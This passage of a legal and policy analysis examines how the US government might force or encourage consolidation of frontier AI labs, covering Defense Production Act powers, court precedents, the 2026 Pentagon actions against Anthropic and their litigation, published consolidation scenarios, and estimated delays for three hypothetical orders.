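| OpenAI and Windsurf, 2025 | Press reports | Reportedly, Microsoft's rights to acquired technology | About two months, then lapsed |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | Google's statement and press reports | Google hired staff and took a licence instead of buying shares | Announced the day OpenAI's deal collapsed |
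| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | Securities filing and press reports | Musk controlled both, and the debt contracts made an exception for him | About a week from the first reports |
| SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 | Securities filing and press reports | Both companies agreed, but they needed regulatory approval | Ten weeks to five months expected |

These times are a poor guide to how long a forced merger would take. The times for the failed deals measure how long it took someone to give up, and the xAI merger closed quickly with one person in control of both companies. None of the attempts reached the state attorneys general, who took more than a year to review OpenAI's recapitalisation.

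The cases also can't show how many obstacles a forced merger would meet, because a voluntary deal ends at the first serious refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped talking before they had to settle what would happen to Microsoft's licence or to Amazon's and Google's investments. If the government had ordered them to continue, they would have had to deal with all of these. There may also have been other talks that never became public, since much of the public detail about the 2023 talks came out only because Musk sued OpenAI.

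Even if the government could compel every board to agree, employees could still resign. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision in five days, less time than it would take to get any of the formal consents to a merger of the company. The government also could not count on OpenAI and Anthropic merging as quickly as xAI did, because no single owner controls both.

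## What a federal order can override

A valid federal law overrides private contracts and state corporate law that conflict with it. Congress could therefore remove every veto described so far by passing a mandate, a law that requires labs to merge or pool their computing power. It has not passed one, so a president who wanted to act in December 2026 would have to use existing laws, chiefly the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950.

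The DPA gives a president far more power over supply contracts than over ownership. A president could probably use it to redirect rented chips and might be able to use it to obtain model weights, but almost certainly could not use it to merge two companies.

### How the Defense Production Act works

Section 101 of the DPA lets the president issue priority orders, which make a company accept a contract needed for national defence and perform it before its other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so the president could not use one to make a researcher work for a joint project.

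The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the second Trump administration has used it to increase mineral and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier lab, but the government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

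A priority order often forces a supplier to break a promise to another customer. Section 707 protects the supplier from damages and penalties for anything it does or fails to do because it complied, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976, a federal appeals court overturned a jury's award to Eastern Air Lines, which had sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War. The court held that delays could be excused even when officials had asked for priority informally.

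Section 707 protects a company from damages or penalties, but it does not clearly stop the other side from ending the contract. A lender that demands early repayment after a default could argue that it is asking only for the money it lent, not for damages or a penalty.

Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives companies that follow it a defence against antitrust suits. They also have a defence against some breach-of-contract claims if they acted during an emergency. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose, and officials must supervise the meetings.

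Such an agreement would suit labs that had already agreed to share chips or research, but nobody has to join. Making one can also be slow. On March 27, 2020, President Trump delegated the power to make these agreements for the pandemic, and the main agreement on medical supplies took effect on August 17, almost five months later.

### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The proposed DPA Modernization Act would extend it by another five years.

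The DPA's priority and allocation powers may have expired on September 30. President Trump signed a stopgap law on September 2 that extends various expiring programmes, generally until December 11, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, but it is unclear whether the DPA is among them. If it is, Congress has to act again within days. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts either a large year-end package or another temporary extension for the programmes that share that deadline.

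Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one of about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and one in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the president cannot issue new orders under section 101. Sections 707 and 708 have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes, so labs could still make a voluntary agreement, and a company that had obeyed an earlier order by breaking a contract would keep its protection.

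### Chips, model weights and mergers

The case for using the DPA on cloud capacity is strong. The act defines facilities to include buildings and services relating to their use, which fairly describes a data centre that rents out computing power. Capacity is scarce, and cloud companies already sell it to many customers, so a priority order would only have to put the government's project ahead of the others.

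The main objection depends on the size of the order. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and critical, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing real hardship. An order for a tenth of Anthropic's chips might not need that finding, but one for most of the country's AI chips probably would. The bill before the U.S. Congress would limit such control to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reports that the extension is essential.

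Model weights are a harder case. The act covers products and technical information related to their use, and a court could decide that weights qualify. But a priority order normally speeds up the sale of something a company already sells. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. They also let a supplier refuse a customer who won't accept its regular terms.

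A lab's own sales could weaken the first objection. Anthropic provides finished Claude models to the Pentagon or its contractors, which run them on their own systems, so it would struggle to claim that it never lets a model leave its control. That claim would be more convincing for an unreleased model or its training code. On terms, Anthropic could point out that its defence contracts had always restricted some uses. The Commerce Department could rewrite its regulations to rule out both arguments, but a lab would then object that the new version went beyond the act. A lab could also object on free-speech grounds to an order to retrain a model.

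Almost nothing in the act supports a forced merger. It covers contracts, materials, services and facilities, and gives the president no power over shares, directors or votes. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

A president could try to get a similar result by allocating several labs' entire computing power to one project. The labs would keep their owners but have no computing power left to train models. Courts would probably be sceptical, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political significance, and the future of the AI industry is surely one. The government would reply that judges should be more reluctant to apply that rule to a wartime production law.

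### Seizure after *Youngstown*

President Truman tried to seize most of the country's steel mills without relying on a statute. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take them over to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power.

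Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence on later cases. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has rejected it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the president seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. A president who seized an AI lab today would face a similar argument, because Congress ended the DPA's requisition power and has never replaced it with one that covers AI companies.

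Congress has left some narrower seizure powers in place. Under the Selective Service Act, the president can order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and can take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. A data centre might count as a plant. A joint project that also served civilians would fit poorly with the requirement that the goods be exclusively for the armed forces. Seizing a plant also would not give the government the company's shares.

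*Youngstown* protects companies less when the government acts as a customer. Anthropic relied on the case in 2026 to challenge President Trump's order that all agencies stop using its products. The judge rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, though the company won on other grounds. Telling agencies what to buy is much easier to defend than taking over a company, so the ruling is little guide to how a court would treat a seizure.

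### When a government order excuses a broken contract

Even without section 707, a company that breaks a contract because of a government order often owes no damages. Most US courts follow a rule that contracts are normally made on the assumption that no such order will make performance impracticable. If an order does, the company no longer has to perform, or can wait until the order ends. The Uniform Commercial Code's version of the rule, which applies to sales of goods, excuses a seller who obeys an order in good faith even if the order later proves invalid.

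Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 similar chips and rents 60,000 of them to Larch, the invented lab, and 40,000 to other customers. A federal order then diverts 25,000 of them to a joint project. If the contracts follow the rule for sales of goods, the cloud company has to divide the remaining 75,000 fairly among its customers. It could cut each customer's chips by a quarter, leaving Larch with 45,000 and the others with 30,000. Larch could not claim damages for the 15,000 chips it lost, but it would not normally have to pay for them either.

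The result changes if the government orders Larch to give up the chips. Larch can still pay, so it probably still owes the rent, as OpenAI would under its contract with CoreWeave. Whoever drafts an order therefore decides who bears much of the disruption by choosing which company to address.

The excuse also depends on the contract and on the company's conduct. The parties can agree that one of them will bear the risk of government action, and large data-centre contracts often deal with this at length. The company must also not be at fault, so if OpenAI lobbied for an order that released it from a promise to Microsoft, Microsoft could argue that OpenAI was at fault for the order.

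### What Congress wrote for the railroads

Congress has already written a merger law that displaced private contracts. For much of the twentieth century, railroads needed approval from a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), to merge. The statute exempted a company in an approved merger "from the antitrust laws and from all other law", as far as necessary to carry out the merger.

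In *Norfolk & Western v. American Train Dispatchers* (1991), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that "all other law" included contracts. Norfolk & Western and Southern Railway had come under common ownership in 1982 with the ICC's approval. In 1986 they proposed to move the work of assigning locomotives from Roanoke to Atlanta, and a union objected that this would violate its collective bargaining agreement. The Court ruled for the railroads, reasoning that a contract is binding only because the law enforces it, so an exemption from all law also removes contractual duties.

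The same statute had already displaced some shareholder rights. In *Schwabacher v. United States* (1948), preferred shareholders in a railroad claimed that its charter and Michigan law entitled them to more than the merger terms gave them. The Court held that the ICC's decision on fair terms determined what they were owed.

But under the railroad law, a merger still needed approval by a majority of shareholder votes, or by whatever larger number state law required. The ICC also could not start a merger. In 1920 Congress had told it to plan the consolidation of the country's railroads into a small number of systems, but had given it no power to compel them. The railroads mostly ignored the plan, and Congress dropped it in 1940. An AI law modeled on the railroad law would remove contractual obstacles after a merger but would leave Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation free to refuse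 one.

Congress has gone further for failing companies. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can transfer its assets and debts "without any approval, assignment, or consent". A 2008 law lets a federal agency take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and exercise the powers of their directors and stockholders. In January 1974 the president signed a law to create a new railroad, Conrail, out of several bankrupt ones, but Conrail did not take over their property until April 1976.

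OpenAI and Anthropic are not bankrupt, so a law that treated them this way would face stronger constitutional challenges. But these statutes contain the wording a complete mandate would need.

| Private right | Under the DPA | What Congress would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote | Survives | That a merger needs no vote, or that an official votes in the shareholders' place |
| Board's approval and duties | Directors must obey a valid order, but the act contains no power to order a merger | That the merger takes effect without the board's approval |
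| OpenAI Foundation's approval and the states' supervision | Survive | An exemption from state charity and corporate law |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Survives | An end to the licence or a limit on what it covers |
| Exclusivity and first-release promises | Give way where they conflict with an order | An exemption that names contracts |
| Supply contracts | Give way to priority orders and allocations | That contracts can pass to the project without consent |
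| Loan covenants | Probably survive | That lenders cannot treat the transfer as a default |

Directors would have the least trouble with a valid order. Delaware law does not let them break the law to make money for stockholders, so a stockholder would have little basis to sue them for obeying the order. They might face a claim if they gave away more than the order required or failed to challenge one that was plainly invalid.

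A lab can refuse to license its models to the government, but a federal statute (28 U.S.C. 1498) largely prevents it from using patents or copyrights to stop the government or its authorised contractors from using them. The lab's usual remedy is a claim for money. The statute could help a joint project use a lab's weights if the government already had a copy, but it does not require the lab to hand them over. It also does not cover trade secrets and would not end Microsoft's licence.

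### The 2026 actions against Anthropic

The government came close to using the DPA on an AI lab in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes his threats: he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

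Anthropic refused on February 26, and Hegseth chose the designation. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two laws. Because the Pentagon never used the DPA, no court has decided whether the act could force a lab to supply a model on the government's terms.

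Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic was the part most relevant to a merger or a shared pool of chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the ban would have made them choose between keeping their defence contracts and supplying Anthropic. A government could threaten the same kind of ban to push a lab into a joint project without ordering it to join.

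In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models. An export restriction can interrupt contracts with foreign customers, but it does not transfer a model to anyone or change who owns the lab. It could even complicate a joint project, because under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher in the United States can count as an export.

On March 9, Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the February and March actions. It needed two because Congress had assigned challenges to one of the designations directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

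| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The February 27 directives and the designation under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Request for a pause | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Decision | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
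| Latest known step | Appeal still open in October | Government opposed a rehearing on November 18 |
| Designation in force | No | Yes |

Anthropic won a final judgment in August that closed the case in the California trial court, but litigation continued in October. The government's earlier appeal against the March injunction was still open at the Ninth Circuit that month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider its loss, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

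In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the procurement law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon had justified its designation with a four-page memorandum that the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote after the February 27 announcements. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from a different official.

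Judge Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case. Using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, but days later the Pentagon called the company a danger to it. A government that wanted to force a lab into a joint project could not easily claim to need the lab's models while blacklisting the company as untrustworthy.

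The D.C. Circuit majority interpreted the other law much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because that case concerned a different law.

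Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. Every lab trains its own models, so this reasoning could apply to other labs that restrict how the government uses their models. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling. As a trade association for computer and communications companies, CCIA has an interest in limiting such powers, but its concern about the ruling's scope seems justified.

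For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but it cannot stop contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act, which the August judgment did not affect. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep following that designation unless a court or agency changes it.

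### How customers, suppliers and investors responded

Before any court acted, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

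The large cloud companies kept investing in Anthropic. In April, after the California injunction blocked the ban on doing business with the company, Amazon and Google promised it more money. Google and Microsoft then bought shares in its November private sale, two months after the D.C. Circuit ruling. They had existing investments to protect, and the injunction made staying much safer. Their behaviour does not show what they would have done if the ban had remained in force.

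Suppliers also supported Anthropic in court through their trade groups. Four technology associations filed a brief for the company in Washington (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), as did a group of mission-driven investors that included the Omidyar Network. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities. Competing labs and suppliers may therefore still resist a federal order together if they fear being the next target.

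### How long courts could delay an order

A lawsuit delays a federal order only if a court pauses the order. The 2026 cases and the steel seizure case took very different lengths of time, but the pause mattered more than the date of the final decision.

| Order | Ruling on a pause | Main decision | Was the order in force in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | Granted after 22 days, then lifted the same day | Struck down after 55 days | Yes |
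| Directives against Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | Granted after 27 days | Struck down after six months | No, from early April |
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act, March 3, 2026 | Refused after 36 days | Upheld after almost seven months | Yes |

The D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation partly because the country was in an active military conflict. It weighed the Pentagon's need to choose its AI suppliers against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court agreed to hear the case quickly and held oral argument on May 19. But it then asked for more written arguments and combined the case with a second one, so the decision took another four months.

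The case could continue well into 2027. The government says it raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Either side could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

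Meanwhile, the Pentagon has got most of what it wanted from the designation. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. Even Judge Lin's rulings did not require it to keep using Claude. If Anthropic wins in Washington, the Pentagon may have almost stopped using Claude by then.

A DPA order for chips would probably also take effect while the courts considered it, because the government could cite national security and a court could order the chips returned later. Owners would have a better chance of pausing a forced merger, because a court could not easily separate two labs after they had shared their weights and research. If the president relied only on the DPA, a judge might well stop the merger within a few weeks and keep it stopped for the six months or more that a decision takes.

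Such an order would also attract more lawsuits than the actions against Anthropic did. The OpenAI Foundation, two state attorneys general, Anthropic's founders and Microsoft could each sue over different rights, possibly in different courts. In 2026, a dispute with just one company led to two conflicting rulings on whether the government had violated that company's constitutional rights.

Congress can write a statute to reduce this delay. Its 2008 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bars courts from restraining the federal agency that runs them, and Judge Lin's final injunction excluded the agency's work running the two companies. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, almost nine months after the president signed it and two days before the deadline for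 a sale. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, causing more of the delay than the courts did.

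## What consolidation scenarios assume, and how three orders would fare

Several writers have described how the US government might bring the leading AI labs into one project. Most focus on the speed of AI progress and competition with China, and cover the legal steps in a sentence or a footnote. The labs' charters and contracts show which of these writers' assumptions are realistic.

### A takeover that the rivals accept

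The most detailed account is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published in April 2025. Its fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI computing power, and other US companies have about 50%. OpenBrain already works for the government under a contract with a high priority rating. In August 2027, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' data centres if China threatens the US lead.

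In one of the story's two endings, the president similarly uses the DPA in November to shut down five companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which ends up with 50% of the world's total. The rivals' leaders, who distrust OpenBrain's safety record and want to keep some power, had already accepted what AI Futures Project calls "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the merged project. Five to ten technology executives and a similar number of officials oversee it.

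Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote the story with colleagues, concede in a footnote that the takeover would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' leaders resisted. They assume instead that the leaders accept token payments for the computing power and don't sue.

Few real lab leaders could carry out this bargain alone. Elon Musk probably could for xAI. Sam Altman would need the OpenAI Foundation's written approval to sell material assets. Dario Amodei shares Anthropic's special vote with six other founders, and a trust chooses most of the company's directors.

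If the payments were only token sums, someone would also still have to pay the suppliers. OpenBrain gains 30 percentage points, which is 60% of what the other US companies had. If Anthropic gave up 60% of its rented capacity for a token sum, it would still owe about $42 billion in the year to September 2027 unless its suppliers released it.

In the scenario, company leaders cooperate in return for places in the project, but those places would also help stockholders who sued over the low price. A chief executive who gave up a company's chips and got a seat on the oversight committee would have a personal interest in the deal, and would therefore lose the safe harbour for directors of public benefit corporations.

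The AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, while writing the scenario. The exercises forced the writers to be more concrete, but the published story includes no results on whether a consolidation order survived lawsuits or contract disputes. The exercises are therefore weak evidence about how real courts and suppliers would behave.

FutureSearch (2026) compared the story's use of the DPA to the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026. But the Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, while the fictional president wants chips, which the act covers much more clearly.

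Choosing OpenBrain is also easier in the story than it might be in practice. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) is a variant in which two rivals are only a month behind. Officials would then have less reason to favour one lab, and the rivals would have more to lose by giving up their chips.

### A joint venture in an emergency

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader prediction in 2024 in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government AGI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, or join the cloud companies and the government in a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. Congress would fund the project, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He left the details for "another day".

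His main precedent for speed is the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. But the government's main agreement with companies on medical supplies took almost five months in the same emergency. His other precedent, the Manhattan Project, was slower still. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

Aschenbrenner dismisses special governance structures because they "collapsed the first time they were tested", an apparent reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. But staff and Microsoft defeated the board, and they could resist a government project too. The OpenAI Foundation's powers are also now written into the company's certificate of incorporation.

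Officials have adopted some of the same language. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Federal policy has been more modest so far. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing and early government access to frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

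*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might be able to centralise development by using the Defense Production Act's powers to compel contracts and control the distribution of materials. Those powers could give a project chips, but they could not give it ownership of the labs.

Security is another common argument for a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, merging the labs before vetting their staff could give one spy access to several companies' work.

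### Writers who would avoid a merger

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also disputes the idea that rising costs make one project inevitable, since they might reduce the number of labs without leaving only one. For example, if AI brought in $100 billion a year and each project cost $40 billion, two labs could split the revenue and both make a profit, but three could not.

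One of Forethought's alternatives is a central project that does only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of building a model. Several private companies would then adapt and sell its models. The labs would keep their owners and customers, though the project would still need chips. Another option is to make the leading lab sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. OpenAI's current terms with Microsoft would allow this.

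The AI Futures Project now argues against concentrating AI in one lab, and it never recommended the takeover in its story. Its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040*, recommends a US–China agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

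That plan would avoid merger votes but cause other contract problems. Labs would have to publish research methods they may have promised partners to keep secret. New data centres might have kill switches that a rival country controls, and banks that lend against the chips inside would have good reason to object.

Government shareholding would not merge the labs either. Kalash wants any public stake to be passive, with few or no votes and no immunity from antitrust law. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes even small stakes because political decisions would replace competition. It cites Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. Even with that stake, under the present charters, the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, and half of Anthropic's Class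 A shares would carry only about 25% of the general vote.

A government can also encourage mergers without ordering them. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen defence executives to expect deep and lasting budget cuts. Dozens of contractors became five within a couple of decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Pentagon had that influence because it was the industry's main customer. AI labs depend much more on private customers and investors, so a similar warning would probably have less effect on them.

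Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both labs into public agencies if investors abandon them, with product development separate from computing operations. Insolvency would remove some obstacles, because a bankrupt company can usually abandon expensive supply contracts and leave the suppliers with claims for damages. But Microsoft could probably keep its licence, because US bankruptcy law generally lets licensees keep using licensed technology.

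### Order A: a statute merging OpenAI and Anthropic

The tables below list the obstacles to three possible orders. Each delay is inferred from earlier cases, many of them in other industries. Some delays would overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

| Obstacle | Who holds the right | Does the statute remove it? | What remains | Delay (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the merger | Both boards, OpenAI's stockholders and Anthropic's founders | Yes, if it says that no approval is necessary | Claims for compensation | None, or 2 to 9 months if a court pauses the merger |
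| Protection of charitable assets | OpenAI Foundation; Delaware's and California's attorneys general | Only with an exemption from state charity law | The Foundation's claim to a fair price | None with the exemption; up to 13 months without it |
| Choice of directors | The Foundation and Anthropic's trust | Only if it says who appoints the new board | Disputes over the company's mission | No comparable case |
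| Licence to OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Only if it ends or narrows the licence | Microsoft's access, or its claim for compensation | About 2 months to renegotiate, possibly after the merger |
| Supply contracts and loans | Cloud companies, chip owners and lenders | Only if it transfers the contracts and bars defaults | The bills and debts | None, or up to 27 months if officials must plan each transfer |
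| Staff cooperation | Employees | No | Resignations | Could begin within days |

The range for a court pause comes from how long courts took to decide the steel seizure case (55 days), the California case over the directives against Anthropic (six months) and the TikTok case (almost nine months). The 13 months come from Delaware's review of OpenAI's recapitalisation. The 27 months are the time between the law that created the railroad Conrail and Conrail's takeover of the bankrupt railroads' property.

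Congress would also need time to pass the statute. It passed the TikTok law about seven weeks after the bill's introduction, but the Conrail law came three and a half years after the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy. If Congress matched the TikTok timetable and no court intervened, the labs could legally merge about two months after the bill's introduction. A pause as long as the TikTok litigation would extend that to 10 or 11 months. Both totals are inferences, and neither includes the time needed to combine the labs' research.

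Claims for compensation would not necessarily delay the merger. In December 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the Conrail law partly because the old railroads could sue the government later if they received too little. OpenAI and Anthropic are solvent and together worth more than $2.5 trillion, so the possible compensation would be far larger. That expense could make Congress hesitate even if the courts would allow the merger.

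### Order B: half of the labs' rented chips for one project

Suppose the president orders cloud companies and chip owners to give one project half of the capacity they rent to several labs, and the project pays the usual rates.

| Obstacle | Who holds the right | Does the order remove it? | What remains | Delay (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of the DPA's powers | Congress | No | Congress may have to renew them | None if they are in force; up to 10 months in past lapses |
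| Capacity reserved for the labs | The labs | Yes, while the order stands | Less capacity for research and customers | None, or 6 to 7 months if a court pauses the order |
| Limits on use and resale | Cloud companies | Yes, because the order is addressed to them | Security and technical terms | Same as above |
| Loan and lease terms | Lenders and chip owners | Probably not | Early repayment if payments fall short | Probably none if the project pays in full |
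| Software for different chips | No one; this is an engineering problem | No | Rewriting and testing code | 3 to 4 months or more |
| Staff for the project | Employees | No | The project has to recruit them | No comparable case |

The labs could challenge an order this large, but the project could use the chips during the lawsuit unless a court paused the order. The range for a pause comes from the 2026 Anthropic cases.

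The software estimate is the weakest because it comes from the Pentagon's replacement of Claude with other models, which is a different job from moving a training run between types of chip. That replacement was about two-thirds complete after three to four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI systems could largely fix the problems of mixed chips at a fictional Chinese project in about a month.

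The project would probably get its first chips within days or weeks but need several months to use most of them well. It could start sooner by taking chips its staff already knew, but it would then take a larger share from the labs that relied on them.

With a narrower purpose, the project might not need half of everyone's chips. In a letter on strategic computing, OpenAI argues that US cyber defenders need the strongest defensive models and secure computing power to run them. A lab could provide both as a service on machines it already rents, without handing over the machines or the weights.

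### Order C: a voluntary programme with antitrust protection

The last order is a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the DPA. The labs stay separate and share some research, safety tests and computing time.

| Obstacle | Who holds the right | Does the order remove it? | What remains | Delay (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law | Federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs | It gives the labs a defence if they follow the agreement | Conduct outside the agreement | About 5 months to set up |
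| Foreign merger rules | UK and EU regulators | No | A possible investigation | 5½ to 15 months, perhaps while work continues |
| Each lab's consent | Its board and, for some transfers, OpenAI's safety committee | No | Any lab can refuse or leave | No limit; the 2023 merger talks ended within days |
| Rights to OpenAI's technology | Microsoft | No | Partners may need a waiver | About 2 months, or no agreement |
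| Use of rented chips | Cloud companies | Mostly no | Consent, unless each lab runs the shared work itself | None if the labs do so |
| Staff cooperation | Employees | No | Some may object to the programme | Probably none, since they keep their employers |

The five-month estimate is based mainly on the 2020 agreement on medical supplies. Microsoft's waiver could take about as long as its last renegotiation, which came two months after OpenAI's Amazon deal, but the talks could run alongside the government's work. If those talks failed, the partnership could collapse, as OpenAI's deal with Windsurf reportedly did.

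If the labs agreed quickly, the programme could probably begin about five months after the government started drafting it. The labs could share some safety research earlier if they followed ordinary antitrust law. The greater risk is that they would share too little. A lab that thought it was ahead could join, contribute old results and keep its best methods to itself.

### Would an emergency speed things up?

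People who expect contracts to yield quickly can argue that a government may need control only briefly. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, four months pass between the first superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. An order that lasted 55 days, as the steel seizure did, would cover almost half that time. Even if judges then returned the chips, the project would still have whatever it had learned from the training runs.

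Judges may also be reluctant to intervene in an emergency, as the D.C. Circuit was when it refused to pause one of the designations of Anthropic. Many suppliers and lenders mainly want to be paid, so a federal guarantee could remove much of their reason to resist. Microsoft agreed to new terms with OpenAI in about two months, even without an emergency.

The same timetable can support the opposite conclusion. If the important period lasts four months, a five-month negotiation is too slow, and even a two-month dispute over Microsoft's rights could use up half of it. A single court order could stop a merger during the emergency, and lawsuits over money could continue long afterward.

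Employees could do the most damage in the first week. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after intense staff protests. By December 2027 in the story, AIs do all the AI research, which would weaken the staff's bargaining position. A government that acted earlier would still need people who understood each lab's code.

The argument for speed is stronger for order B than for order A. Cloud companies can redirect chips without the labs' researchers changing employers, while a forced merger needs the staff to stay. Courts are also more likely to pause a merger at the start.
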